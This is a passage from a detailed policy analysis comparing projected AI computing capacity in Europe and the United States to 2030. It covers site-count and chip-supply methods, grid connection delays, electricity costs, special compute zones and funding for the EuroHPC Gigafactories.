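Epoch AI adds a planned site only if construction has started and the site has a significant chance of completion, so its totals exclude American projects that companies abandon before construction. Europe 2031 gives a figure of 21 GW for Europe, which includes projects that have only been announced. Under Epoch AI's rule, no Gigafactory would count yet, because EuroHPC has not chosen any winners, and Sines counts for 233 MW instead of the advertised 1.2 GW. A French project of about 1 GW that Grimm mentions has already lost one of its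 partners, the cloud company Fluidstack.

Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, use another method that treats all countries alike. They multiply each planned site's power by a factor that depends on how far the project has advanced, so an announced site counts for less than one under construction. Delays also matter, since the second building at Sines would open in mid-2028 if it slipped by nine months, as the Prometheus milestone did.

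## Projecting both stocks to 2030

Forecasters use two methods to project AI computing capacity. A site count adds up the data centres that companies and governments plan to open by a given year. A supply projection estimates how many chips the world's factories will make by then and divides them among regions. The site count by Andersson Lipcsey and Negele gives Europe about 3.2 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in 2030, while extending recent chip sales gives between 9 and 73 million. The methods also lead to different conclusions about whether Europe is catching up with the United States.

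### How a site count works

An analyst makes a site count by listing the known projects, giving each an opening date, deciding which are likely enough to include, and converting their sizes into H100e. The choice of which projects to include affects the total most. Epoch AI counts a planned site only after construction has started, while Europe 2031 counts most sites that developers have announced. The conversion is also uncertain. A gigawatt of new chips provides about one million H100e today and will probably provide 2.5 to 3.2 million in 2030.

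Site counts are most reliable for the next year or two, because developers are already building most of what will open then. They miss much of what will open later, because companies have not yet announced it. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) shows how quickly the announcements run out by adding up the existing and planned clusters on Epoch AI's list by opening year. The table converts the paper's totals from 16-bit speeds into H100e.

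| End of year | United States | EU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.0 million | 0.16 million | 19:1 |
| 2026 | 10.1 million | 0.26 million | 39:1 |
| 2027 | 15.9 million | 0.28 million | 56:1 |
| 2028 | 15.9 million | 2.6 million | 6:1 |
| 2029 | 15.9 million | 2.6 million | 6:1 |
| 2030 | 41.3 million | 2.6 million | 16:1 |

The list contains no American cluster due to open in 2028 or 2029, although American companies will certainly keep building in those years. The American total then jumps by 25 million H100e in 2030, partly because the Federal Reserve assigned some undated planned clusters to that year. Almost 90% of the EU's total for 2030 arrives in 2028. The US-to-EU ratio falls from 56:1 to 6:1 in one year and later rises to 16:1, almost entirely because of the dates of a few very large projects.

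### RAND's totals for 2030

Andersson Lipcsey and Negele also made a site count. The table adds the growth that their totals imply.

| | Start of 2026 | 2030 | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 123,000 H100e | 3.2 million H100e | 26-fold | 2.3-fold |
| United States | 1.4 million H100e | at least 19.4 million H100e | 14-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Ratio | 11:1 | 6:1 | | |
| Difference | 1.3 million H100e | 16.2 million H100e | | |

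The yearly rates assume four years between the two dates, so they are the fourth roots of the total growth (26^(1/4) ≈ 2.3 and 14^(1/4) ≈ 1.9). If the totals are for the end of 2030, the period is five years and the rates fall to 1.9 and 1.7.

Europe's stock grows faster in percentage terms but gains about 3.1 million H100e over the period, compared with 18 million for the United States. The ratio between the two stocks matters more for whether Europe could train a model as large as the biggest American ones, and the difference between them matters more for how many customers each region's data centres can serve.

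### Whether the gap is really narrowing

RAND's 2030 projection of 19.4 million for the United States looks far too low, because the country probably has more chips than that already. Epoch AI estimated that Google owned around 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, so manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then. About 14 million of those were probably in the United States. The world's stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and at that rate the American stock would reach about 36 million by the end of 2026.

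Europe's 3.2 million also looks low by the same calculation. A 5% share of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 was about 1 million. If that stock grew 2.6-fold in 2026, it would reach 2.6 million by the end of the year and pass 3.2 million early in 2027. Both RAND totals include only projects that analysts can identify, so neither is a forecast of all the chips in a region.

The apparent narrowing of the gap depends on site counts missing the same share of future capacity on both sides, but they probably miss a larger share in the United States. American companies often announce a site only when they are about to build it or have already begun, but Europe's Gigafactories have a public size and budget before anyone has chosen the sites. A list made in 2026 can therefore include much of what Europe hopes to open in 2030 and little of what American companies will open that year.

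An error in either projection could remove the narrowing. The ratio would stay at 11:1 if the American total for 2030 were 36 million H100e instead of 19.4 million. The Federal Reserve's series reaches 41 million, although it includes every American plan on the list, however uncertain. The ratio would also stay at 11:1 if the United States had 19.4 million but Europe delivered only 53% of its planned total. Such a shortfall is quite possible because many European projects still lack permits, finance or a grid connection.

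There are also reasons to expect the gap to narrow somewhat. Europe's stock is so small that a few large campuses can multiply it, and American companies are already filling some of them, as Microsoft is at Sines in Portugal. Limits on power and permits are pushing some of American developers' new capacity abroad, according to *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026), a review of the arguments by the AI policy think tank The Future Society. Xie and colleagues project that the electricity used by AI data centres will grow 28-fold in the United Kingdom between 2024 and 2030, compared with 4.7-fold in the United States, but by only 67% in the Netherlands.

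The American share of newly delivered capacity was still rising in the first half of 2026, so Europe had not yet begun to catch up by the middle of the year.

### The Europe 2031 forecast

Europe 2031 combines the two methods. It projects the world's total from chip supply and Europe's part from a list of data centres, then calculates Europe's share.

The world total is based on an April 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, of 435 GW of AI capacity by 2030. Europe 2031 expects slower growth because of limits on chip production. It projects that annual growth, which has already slowed from 3.4-fold to about 2.2-fold, will fall to 1.25-fold by 2031. Capacity would then rise from about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 to 373 GW by 2031, a twelvefold increase.

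Europe 2031 checks this total against the supply of EUV lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits on advanced chips. The check has three steps:

- Following an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel, the world will have around 700 EUV machines by 2031.
- If those machines made nothing but AI chips from 2026 onwards, they could produce 780 to 870 GW of them.
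- If half of their capacity went to AI chips, they could produce 390 to 430 GW.

The forecast of 373 GW is below even the last figure. Since 30 GW of that total already existed at the start of 2026, factories would have to make only about 343 GW of new capacity, which would take 39 to 44% of what the EUV machines could do.

The check shows the machines could supply this many chips, but other parts of the supply chain may limit production first. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* identifies advanced wafers (the silicon discs on which factories print the chips), high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging as the main bottlenecks. All three have been scarce since 2023.

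The database gives Europe almost 21 GW by 2031. *Europe 2031* puts Europe's share of the world total at roughly 5% now, 8% in 2028 and slightly above 5% in 2031. It expects China to have around 15% in 2031 and all other countries outside the United States and Europe about 11%. That leaves a little less than 70% for the United States, or about 255 GW, twelve times Europe's capacity.

The rise and fall of Europe's share probably comes in part from the way Europe 2031 combines a database of projects with a world total based on chip supply. If world growth slows steadily, the world would have about 160 GW at the end of 2028, and Europe's 8% would be 13 GW. Europe would then add about 11 GW over 2027 and 2028 but only 8 GW over the following three years. The database has fewer projects for those later years because developers have not announced them all yet, while the world total keeps growing.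 According to Europe 2031, announced sites that never open should offset some of the missing projects.

The projected growth in Europe's share also depends on the starting estimate. The share would nearly double by 2031 from the 3% that the database implies for the end of 2026, but would hardly change from the 5% that Europe 2031 assumes.

The forecast for other countries is even less certain than Europe's. Gigawatt-scale announcements in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil add up to almost 24 GW, slightly more than Europe's total for 2031. Europe 2031 rates these projects as riskier than European ones but still forecasts that the rest of the world will finish ahead of Europe, because countries such as Australia, Malaysia and Japan are planning many smaller sites.

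### What a 15% share would require

In an alternative scenario, European governments pursue a much more ambitious policy from 2026 and aim for 15% of the world's AI capacity by 2031. With 373 GW worldwide, that is about 56 GW, or 35 GW more than in the main forecast. Most of the extra capacity would open in 2030 and 2031, because large data centres take several years to plan and build.

Europe 2031 assumes that each additional chip in Europe is one fewer somewhere else, because demand is so high that factories already make nearly as many as they can. As Europe added chips, the American share would fall by about nine percentage points to around 60%, leaving it about four times Europe's. China's share would fall by only about 1.5 points because China increasingly makes its own chips.

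Europe would need American companies to agree to this shift, since they design most of the chips and own most of the data centres. Europe 2031 expects that European governments could attract their investment with better conditions for building. It also expects governments to bargain using Europe's position in the chip supply chain, where the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. Europe 2031 presents the alternative as the result of a successful policy, not as the likely outcome. Even if the policy succeeded, Europe's share of compute would remain well below its roughly 25% share of the world economy.

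### A lower estimate from disclosed plans

In November 2026 Xie and colleagues projected a world total of 48.5 GW in 2030, up from 13.8 GW in 2024. The United States would have 35.3 GW, or 73%, China 2.5 GW and the United Kingdom 1.4 GW. The world total is about an eighth of the total that Europe 2031 projects for 2031, and the extra year of growth explains little of the difference.

Most of the difference comes from Xie and colleagues' criteria for counting a site. They inventoried 9,946 data centres of all kinds but count only 391 as AI sites in 2030. A site qualifies if public evidence shows that it has AI hardware, or if its power, cooling and other features resemble those of confirmed AI sites. They leave the rest unclassified, including ordinary cloud data centres that may hold many AI chips.

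They also discount sites that do qualify. For borderline cases, they repeated the classification 5,000 times with small random changes and weighted each site by the fraction of runs in which it counted as an AI site, so a site that qualified in half the runs counts for half its power. Their discount for unfinished projects lowers the total further.

The result is a cautious total of plans that are already public. Europe 2031's figures imply that the world will have about 66 GW by the end of 2026, more than Xie and colleagues project for 2030. Xie and colleagues' estimate of 35.3 GW for the United States is still higher than RAND's 19.4 million H100e, because it would come to about 24 million H100e even if the chips were no more efficient than the H100.

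The estimates agree much better on the American share than on the total. The 73% is close to the 72% share of chips added since 2022 in customs records, and to Europe 2031's figure of just under 70%. The results for Europe differ more. The United Kingdom ranks third in the world with 1.4 GW, so no EU country can have more than that, while Europe 2031 projects about 7.8 GW for France alone in 2031. Large early-stage French projects probably account for much of the difference, because Xie and colleagues discount them heavily and Europe 2031 mostly counts them in full.

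### How fast chip sales are growing

A supply projection starts with the chips already sold. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 7 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2024 and 9.7 million in the first nine months of 2025. If the trend continued in the last quarter, sales for all of 2025 were about 14 million, and the year-end stock was a little over 20 million.

The analyst then chooses a growth rate, and small changes in it have large effects over several years. In early 2026 Epoch AI estimated that quarterly sales had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October it put the rate since 2024 at about 2.5-fold. The earlier estimate included the surge of 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Over four years, yearly sales would grow 119-fold at the 3.3-fold rate and 39-fold at the 2.5-fold rate.

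Sales may already be growing more slowly than 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI found some evidence of a slowdown since 2024, but it was not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a pause between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Rubin sales in the coming quarters should show whether there is a lasting slowdown.

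### Low, middle and high cases for Europe

The three cases below run from the end of 2025 to the start of 2030, the same four years as the RAND projection. They all begin with a stock of 20 million H100e and assume that sales in 2026 were 2.5 times those of 2025, or 35 million. After 2026, yearly sales grow 1.5-fold in the low case, 2-fold in the middle case and 2.5-fold in the high case. No organisation has published these cases. In the middle case, sales are:

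- 2026: 14 million × 2.5 = 35 million H100e
- 2027: 35 million × 2 = 70 million
- 2028: 70 million × 2 = 140 million
- 2029: 140 million × 2 = 280 million

Adding these to the original 20 million gives a world stock of 545 million H100e, and a 5% share gives Europe about 27 million.

The sales path in this calculation puts the world's stock at about 34 million H100e in mid-2026, close to the 33 million implied by Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to 12.6 million in mid-2025, and it found 2.6-fold growth over the following year.

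The cases also use different regional shares. The low case gives Europe 3%, the share implied by Europe 2031's database for the end of 2026, and the United States 78%, its share of new capacity in early 2026. The middle case gives Europe 5% and the United States 70%. The high case gives Europe 8%, Europe 2031's peak for 2028, and the United States 70%.

| Case | World stock | Europe's share | Europe | United States | Ratio |
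|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 304 million H100e | 3% | 9 million H100e | 237 million H100e | 26:1 |
| Middle | 545 million H100e | 5% | 27 million H100e | 381 million H100e | 14:1 |
| High | 908 million H100e | 8% | 73 million H100e | 636 million H100e | 9:1 |

World growth affects both regions equally, so the ratio between their stocks depends only on their shares. Faster chip production would give Europe many more chips without improving its ratio to the United States. The absolute gap widens in every case, and most in the high case, where it exceeds 560 million H100e.

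Converting the cases into gigawatts shows which are plausible. If new chips provide one million H100e per gigawatt in 2026 and that figure rises 1.26-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI assumes for planned clusters, the world would have about 215 GW at the start of 2030 in the low case, 350 GW in the middle case and 545 GW in the high case. Europe 2031's forecast implies around 300 GW in 2030, between the low and middle cases.

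The high case is probably out of reach. Factories would have to make about 515 GW of AI chips by the end of 2029, more than half of what all EUV capacity could produce by 2031. Sales can grow 2.5-fold a year for another year or two, but to keep that up until 2030, chipmakers would have to expand much faster than Europe 2031 projects.

Every case counts chips sold, including some that would not yet be running. The world's stock roughly doubles in the last year of the middle case, so a six-month delay between sale and operation would leave Europe with about 19 million H100e running out of 27 million sold. Retired chips matter much less, since even scrapping every chip sold before 2026 would cut the world total in the middle case by less than 4%.

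The low case still gives Europe almost three times RAND's 3.2 million. RAND's European totals cover roughly 12% of the estimated stock at the start of 2026 and about 12% of the middle case for 2030. Its American coverage falls from about 10% to only 5% over the same period. If the regions keep their present shares of chip sales, this drop in American coverage accounts for the whole narrowing from 11:1 to 6:1. The comparison cannot prove that the shares will stay the same, because the middle case assumes they will.

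### What tripling Europe's data centres would do

In 2025 the EU announced that it would at least triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Tripling in that time requires growth of 17 to 25% a year, while the world's AI capacity is currently more than doubling each year. The Future Society points out that Europe's share would fall even if the EU met its target, because some projections show the world's capacity growing much more than threefold by 2030.

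A region's future share is its present share multiplied by its own growth and divided by the world's growth. If Europe's AI capacity tripled while the world's grew twelvefold, as Europe 2031 forecasts by 2031, its share would fall from 5% to about 1.2%:

5% × 3 ÷ 12.4 ≈ 1.2%

To stay at 5%, Europe would have to grow twelvefold too, from about 1.5 GW to more than 18 GW.

However, the target covers all data centres, including those for ordinary cloud computing, so AI capacity could grow much more than threefold within it. Europe's data centres had 14.8 GW of IT power in total in 2025, though this includes countries outside the EU and so is only a rough guide to what the target means. Tripling that figure would add about 30 GW, bringing the total to about 44 GW. Europe 2031's forecast of 21 GW for AI would take about two thirds of the increase, and Europe would keep a little over 5% of the world's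 capacity.

If every additional gigawatt went to AI, Europe would have about 31 GW of AI capacity, or 8% of the world total in 2031. A 15% share would require 56 GW for AI alone, which is more than Europe's total data-centre capacity would be after tripling.

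## Electricity and grid connections

The projections to 2030 assume that new sites will get electricity on time, but many in Europe will not. A data centre usually takes one to two years to build, but a grid connection in the EU takes two to ten years, according to the International Energy Agency's *Overcoming energy constraints is key to delivering on Europe's data centre goals* (2025).

### From application to power

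A developer first looks for land near a high-voltage line or substation. Training can be done far from users, but live inference usually has to return results within about 200 milliseconds. That favours sites near large cities, where grids tend to be most crowded, according to *From Chips to Grids*, a May 2026 study by the think tank interface.

The developer then asks the grid operator for a maximum import capacity, the most power the site may draw at any moment. A cluster of 100 to 300 megawatts (MW) typically connects at 110 to 220 kilovolts. The operator studies whether the existing lines and transformers can carry the extra load, even when one of them is out of service. If the existing network can't, the operator has to reinforce it, often including the 380-kilovolt lines further upstream. Reinforcement is usually the slowest step. Mercer (2026), in *Why some data centers wait years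 for electricity*, puts the time for new grid infrastructure at 5 to 15 years.

Meanwhile the project waits in a queue with other applicants, many of whom may never build anything. In Great Britain, the capacity that grid operators had offered to new consumers rose from 41 gigawatts (GW) in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to the National Law Review's *The New Race for Power*. Peak demand there is about 45 GW. Holding a place cost developers little, so they had reason to apply early and in several locations. The national system operator counted around 140 data centres asking for roughly 50 GW, but only 71 of them, accounting for around 20 GW, had a financial commitment and a final investment decision.

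By July 2026 the queue for the British transmission grid contained 315 data-centre projects with a combined demand of 73 GW, according to Envirotec's *Ofgem proposes grid connection fees to deter speculative data centre projects* (2026). Ofgem, the regulator, has proposed charging data centres a commitment fee and removing projects from the queue if they miss deadlines for showing progress on finance and planning. Removing speculative projects would shorten the wait without new power lines, but the projects with firm funding would still add demand equal to almost half of Britain's current peak.

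In the last stage, the operator connects the site's own substation, where transformers reduce the voltage in steps for the servers. During a power cut, batteries power the site until backup generators start. Ofgem plans to let developers build their own high-voltage links instead of waiting for the transmission company to build them.

### Waiting times in Europe and the United States

The most recent European figure comes from a survey by AVK, a power equipment supplier. Data centres of 100 MW or more wait an average of 6.1 years for a grid connection, and only 1% of new or expanded sites get one within a year, according to TechRadar's *European data center builders could be waiting six years to get connected*. AVK benefits when customers worry about the grid, but its average falls well within the IEA's range. Amazon's head of energy markets for the region said the company wants to expand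 within two years but connections take up to seven, according to ITPro's *Grid constraints are slowing down AWS infrastructure plans across Europe*.

*Европа не подпускает американского облачного гиганта к своим электросетям* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site CNews, reports the IEA's figures for the United States for 2025.

| Market | Typical wait | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
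| EU, depending on the country | 2 to 10 years | IEA, November 2025 |
| Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris, Dublin | 7 to 10 years on average | IEA, November 2025 |
| Most congested European hubs | up to 13 years | Ember, cited by interface, June 2025 |
| European sites of 100 MW or more | 6.1 years on average | AVK, reported by TechRadar, December 2026 |
| Great Britain | 7 or 8 years | National Law Review, 2026 |
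| United States | 1 to 3 years on average | IEA, reported by CNews, 2025 |
| Northern Virginia | about 7 years | IEA, reported by CNews, 2025 |

The American average covers grid connections in general, and very large sites probably wait longer. Getting connected in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, is no quicker than in the European hubs. American developers can build in Texas, Ohio or Indiana instead, as the owners of the largest AI campuses have done.

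The energy think tank Ember reported in 2025 that Dublin was effectively closed to new data centres until 2028, and Frankfurt and the Netherlands until at least 2030. The Dublin restrictions have stalled €8 to 10 billion of investment, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026). Data centres already use 22% of Ireland's electricity.

At an average wait of 6.1 years, a large site opening by the end of 2030 had to apply for a grid connection by late 2024. A developer that applies today would get power in early 2033. Most of the large sites running in Europe in 2030 must therefore already have a connection or a place well up the queue, unless they find a location with an unusually short wait. An AI Gigafactory consortium can hardly meet EuroHPC's 18-month deadline unless it has secured its power before it bids.

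### How much of Europe's capacity AI chips would need

The IEA expects the capacity of all Europe's data centres, including those for ordinary cloud services, to grow by about 70%, from 16 GW in 2024 to 27 GW in 2030. Developers have announced about 21 GW of new capacity, equal to 130% of the installed capacity. The IEA therefore expects only a little over half of the announced capacity to be working by 2030, partly because of grid congestion.

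Andersson Lipcsey and Negele project 3.2 million H100e for Europe in 2030. This capacity would need about 3.2 GW if all the chips were GB200s, or perhaps 2 GW if later sites used more efficient chips. The table compares this with the other projections, using the same assumptions about future chips as before.

| Projection for Europe | Power needed | Share of the IEA's 27 GW |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 3.2 million H100e | 2 to 3.2 GW | 7 to 12% |
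| Low case, 9 million H100e | 6.5 GW | 24% |
| Middle case, 27 million H100e | 17.5 GW | 65% |
| Europe 2031, for 2031 | 21 GW | 78% |
| High case, 73 million H100e | 44 GW | 160% |

The IEA expects Europe's data centres to add 11 GW in total. The RAND projection would fit easily within that, but the middle case would not, because AI alone would need about 16 GW more than it uses now. Either European grids will connect new sites much faster than the IEA expects, or Europe's share of the world's AI chips will fall below 5%. Given present waiting times, the second looks more likely. Roland Berger's *Data center study 2026* (2026) also expects Europe's share of data-centre capacity to decline because of connection times, energy costs and complex regulation.

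RAND projects that the gap will narrow, but delays could also prevent this. The narrowing disappears if Europe completes only 53% of its planned AI capacity, and the IEA expects about 54% of all announced data-centre capacity to open by 2030. The two figures cover different lists of projects, and RAND leaves out the least certain ones, so the share of AI capacity that opens may be higher. However, AI sites are larger than most data centres and so harder to connect.

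European data centres use roughly 70 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, and the IEA forecasts 115 TWh for 2030, according to *Powering the Future of AI* (Hemmati, Oluleye and Charitopoulos, 2026). Other forecasts range from 150 to 287 TWh. AI chips that need 3.2 GW would use about 22 TWh a year if they ran at 80% of full power. They would account for a fifth of the IEA's forecast consumption but only 12% of the 27 GW of capacity, because AI clusters run closer to full power than the average data centre. If all 27 GW ran at full power all year, they would use about 237 TWh, so the IEA's forecast implies that the average data centre draws only about half of its rated power.

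Europe as a whole will have enough electricity for these chips. The IEA expects data centres to account for only 10% of the growth in EU electricity demand to 2030. But there are not enough lines and substations where developers want to build.

### When the price of power matters

The European Commission estimates that electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China. That difference can determine where a company builds an aluminium smelter, because electricity is one of a smelter's largest costs. It matters less for an AI cluster, where most of the money goes on chips.

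At Epoch AI's prices, each megawatt of IT power costs $26 million for servers and networks and $12 million for the site. ThinkSet, a magazine published by the consultancy BRG, gives similar costs for Europe, at $10 million to $15.4 million per megawatt for construction in the main hubs and up to $25 million for the computing equipment.

Suppose the servers last five years and the buildings 15. Spreading the cost evenly gives $5.2 million a year for servers and $0.8 million for buildings, or $6 million for each megawatt of IT power. If cooling and other overheads add 20%, each megawatt of IT power requires about 10,500 megawatt-hours of electricity a year at full load. The table uses $70 per megawatt-hour, a round figure for an American price, and then two and three times that price.

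| Price per megawatt-hour | Electricity per year | Electricity's share of total cost | Increase in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | $0.74 million | 11% | – |
| $140 | $1.47 million | 20% | 11% |
| $210 | $2.21 million | 27% | 22% |

Doubling the electricity price raises the cluster's cost by 11%, and tripling it raises the cost by 22%. The calculation leaves out interest and staff, and including them would make electricity's share even smaller.

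A late grid connection costs much more than expensive electricity. Servers that arrive a year before the power lose about $5.2 million in value per megawatt while they stand idle. That equals the extra cost of paying twice the American electricity price for seven years. Developers can avoid this loss by ordering chips only when the power is certain, but then they give up a year of revenue. A company that trains frontier models would also fall a year behind competitors whose largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year.

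In the investment model behind the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, time to power also matters most, and energy costs and tax incentives are secondary. Operators seem to agree, since 49% in AVK's survey named connection time as a consideration in choosing a site, while 22% named electricity costs.

Electricity prices matter more once a developer can choose between sites with equally quick connections. Mistral has committed €1.2 billion to a cluster in Sweden, where electricity is relatively cheap and mostly low-carbon. In April 2026 OpenAI paused a data-centre project in the United Kingdom, citing high electricity costs and uncertain regulation. Companies that sell inference also compete on price, and their customers can often use a data centre in another country, so an extra 11 to 22% may lose them customers.

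Electricity prices matter most for older chips, because once an owner has paid off its H100s, electricity makes up much of the remaining cost of running them. One H100 and its share of the site's equipment use up to 12.7 megawatt-hours a year. That much electricity costs about $890 at the lowest price in the table and $2,670 at the highest. European owners therefore have more reason to retire old chips early, which would reduce Europe's stock.

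### Why AI clusters are difficult for the grid

Ordinary data centres run many unrelated tasks whose changes in power use partly cancel out, whereas thousands of chips in an AI cluster often do the same thing at the same time. In measurements reproduced by Interface, a single GPU drew about 430 watts almost without interruption during training, with short dips about every five and a half hours. During inference, its power rose to about 100 watts, jumped above 300 and fell again in a cycle of about 25 seconds.

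A cluster that runs day and night needs as much power on a still winter evening as at noon in summer, whereas a factory can sometimes move a shift. When there is little wind or sun, countries with few nuclear plants or reservoirs have to burn gas to meet this steady demand. For this reason, Hemmati and colleagues, who modelled the power systems of 33 European countries, find little growth in data centres in Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland after 2030.

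Rapid changes in demand are a separate problem because supply has to match demand at every moment. Large GPU clusters can change their demand by hundreds of megawatts within seconds, according to research reviewed by interface. Grid operators keep power plants running below capacity so that they can respond, and all customers share the cost of this reserve. In training runs, demand can rise 15 to 25% above its normal level when the chips start up together, and it drops suddenly if a run crashes.

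Grid operators also have to build for the maximum that each customer has reserved, whether or not the customer uses it. European data centres use on average 44% of the grid capacity in their contracts, and those in Norway use 30%, according to Ember. The rest is unavailable to other applicants, including wind and solar farms.

The Gigafactories may use electricity especially inefficiently. Interface expects them to serve many small users instead of one large AI developer, which would keep chip utilization at only 35 to 45%. Idle chips still draw considerable power, as do the cooling and network equipment. A site of 100,000 advanced chips could therefore draw nearly all of its 200 MW or more while doing less than half the computing it is capable of.

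### Using less power at the right moments

A cluster that can cut its demand for a few hours a year is much easier to connect. The grid has spare capacity most of the time, and operators refuse new customers because of the few hours when it does not. According to interface, the IEA estimates that 30 hours of flexibility a year from Europe's data centres could more than double the grid capacity available to them. A study for Belgium's grid operator found many more possible locations that needed no major grid reinforcement for data centres that could run flexibly for about 5% of their operating time.

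A cluster idle for thirty hours, about 0.3% of a year, would waste roughly $26,000 per megawatt at the costs above, with electricity at $140. That is a tiny fraction of the cost of waiting one year for a connection. Even the 5% in the Belgian study would waste about $370,000 per megawatt a year if the cluster stopped completely for all of that time.

In a British trial, the cloud company Nebius, the software company Emerald AI, the grid company National Grid and the research institute EPRI reduced an AI cluster's electricity demand by 10 to 40% for ten hours. The most important tasks kept 99% of their normal performance. Training is best suited to such reductions because the operator can save the model and resume later, while live users expect prompt responses.

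Most data centre operators prefer batteries or their own generators to interrupting work, since restarting a large training run is expensive. A contract for a "non-firm" connection can change that preference by giving the customer power sooner in return for letting the grid operator limit its supply under agreed conditions. The IEA recommends these connections for crowded parts of the grid.

### Where Europe has spare power

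France is in the strongest position. Its nuclear plants provide steady low-carbon electricity, and France remains a good location for data centres in every scenario modelled by Hemmati and colleagues. But French planners intended the spare grid capacity for electric transport and heating. According to interface, AI clusters have claimed it faster, so a future French government may face pressure to reserve some for those uses.

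The Nordic countries have abundant hydropower, about 55 GW in the model, and already host much of Europe's AI capacity. In winter, however, demand peaks and wind can fail for days. They have few gas plants to fill the gap and would have to import more electricity. The outlook depends heavily on how steady data centres' electricity demand is. When Hemmati and colleagues used a steadier demand pattern, taken from British data centres, Nordic capacity could grow to four times its 2030 level. With the more variable American pattern, growth after 2030 was much weaker. Steadier clusters would therefore let Europe make fuller use of Nordic hydropower.

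In the same model, Spain and Portugal could host about 16 GW of new data centres by 2050, powered by solar, wind and batteries with gas as backup. The IEA also sees new hubs emerging in Spain and Finland, but most announced capacity is in the existing hubs, where grid connection queues are longest.

Former industrial sites could be quicker than any of these. A closed coal plant often still has a high-voltage connection built for hundreds of megawatts and land already zoned for industry. In Greece, the power company PPC is building data centres in former lignite mines in West Macedonia.

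The think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) proposes to use such places as "special compute zones". Under the plan in CFG's *AI data centres in Europe*, an EU regulation would require most member states to set up at least one zone with:

- 200 MW of power at first, growing to between 500 and 1,000 MW by 2030
- a single office that handles every permit, including the grid connection
- a limit of 180 days for a decision, compared with more than two years in most member states today
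- automatic approval if the authorities miss their deadline

If 20 countries each opened one zone at the initial size, Europe would gain 4 GW. Filled with GB200s, the zones would hold around 4 million H100e, more than RAND projects for the whole continent in 2030. CFG points to Spain, where a similar automatic approval rule halved permitting times for renewable energy projects.

The European Commission took up part of the idea in its June 2026 proposal for a Cloud and AI Development Act. Data centres in its "acceleration zones" would get permits within 12 months, and a single information point would cover grid applications, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

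Faster permits do not add lines or transformers. One critic quoted in Fierce Network's *Sovereignty plays starring role in EU plan to triple data center capacity* warned that the reform "won't conjure megawatts" where the grid is the real constraint. This objection is strongest for zones on new land, because an old coal plant already has a grid connection and the permit may well be the slower step there. RAND argues for spreading a training run over many smaller sites, partly because developers could then apply to several national grids at once.

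### American limits and on-site gas

American grids are under strain too. The United States had 53.7 GW of data centres in 2025, twice what the IEA expects Europe to have in 2030. In Northern Virginia, planned gas-fired capacity stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and then rose by 20% in 2025. Some utilities there have kept coal plants open longer to meet demand.

The largest AI companies have responded by building their own power supply. A developer brings in a gas pipeline, or uses one nearby, and installs turbines or engines beside the data centre. The site can then start operating before the grid connection is ready, and the generators can serve as backup afterwards. SpaceXAI used this approach at Colossus 2.

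On-site gas generation avoids the wait for a grid connection, but building the power plant can also run late, as it did at Meta's Prometheus campus.

European developers are also turning to on-site power. In AVK's survey, two in five new or expanded projects planned to generate some of their own electricity within five years, mostly from fuel cells and solar panels. Some European operators have reportedly connected directly to gas-fired power plants to avoid the queues, according to Digital Watch's *Europe’s AI future increasingly depends on electricity and power infrastructure*.

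Gas is riskier in Europe than in the United States because Europe has limited supplies of its own, as ECFR's *Fast energy* points out. The war in Iran and the long closure of the Strait of Hormuz have shown how exposed importers are to distant conflicts. By the calculation above, though, a developer could pay three times the American price for electricity and still be better off if its own generators let a finished site open several years sooner.

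## Money, permits and politics

A site with a grid connection still needs an owner who can pay for its chips. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele say a lack of European capital is the main reason Europe lags in frontier AI, although their report focuses on power, the small stock of chips and the difficulty of coordinating governments.

### Who pays on each side

Private companies pay for the computing clusters in the United States. The biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on them in 2026, or 2% of American GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Carnegie puts worldwide spending on data centres at almost $1 trillion, which leaves about a third for everyone else, including China, the Gulf states and Europe. Much of the American money comes from older businesses such as online advertising and ordinary cloud computing. Meta alone will invest $125 billion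 this year, more than Germany's defence budget, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). No European technology company earns enough to spend on that scale.

Developers without their own data centres rent computing capacity. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI $1.25 billion a month through 2029 for capacity at Colossus. That is $15 billion a year, more than the €10 billion (about $11.5 billion) of public money planned for Europe's Gigafactories. A long contract like this also helps the site's owner borrow.

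European governments have mostly paid for AI computing through EuroHPC. The Next Web (2026) reports roughly €10 billion in EU and national funding for EuroHPC's supercomputers and AI Factories from 2021 to 2027. The biggest American companies together spend that much on clusters in about six days.

The EU was to pay 17% of the cost of the Gigafactories, national governments another 17% and industry the remaining 66%, according to Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*. In practice the public share will be smaller. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, citing unnamed people involved in the bids, reports that the 34% public share applies only to the AI chips, not to buildings, network connections, software, staff or electricity. Even if it covered all the servers and networks, it would come to only about 23% of a site's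 cost at Epoch AI's prices.

### What a 100,000-chip site costs

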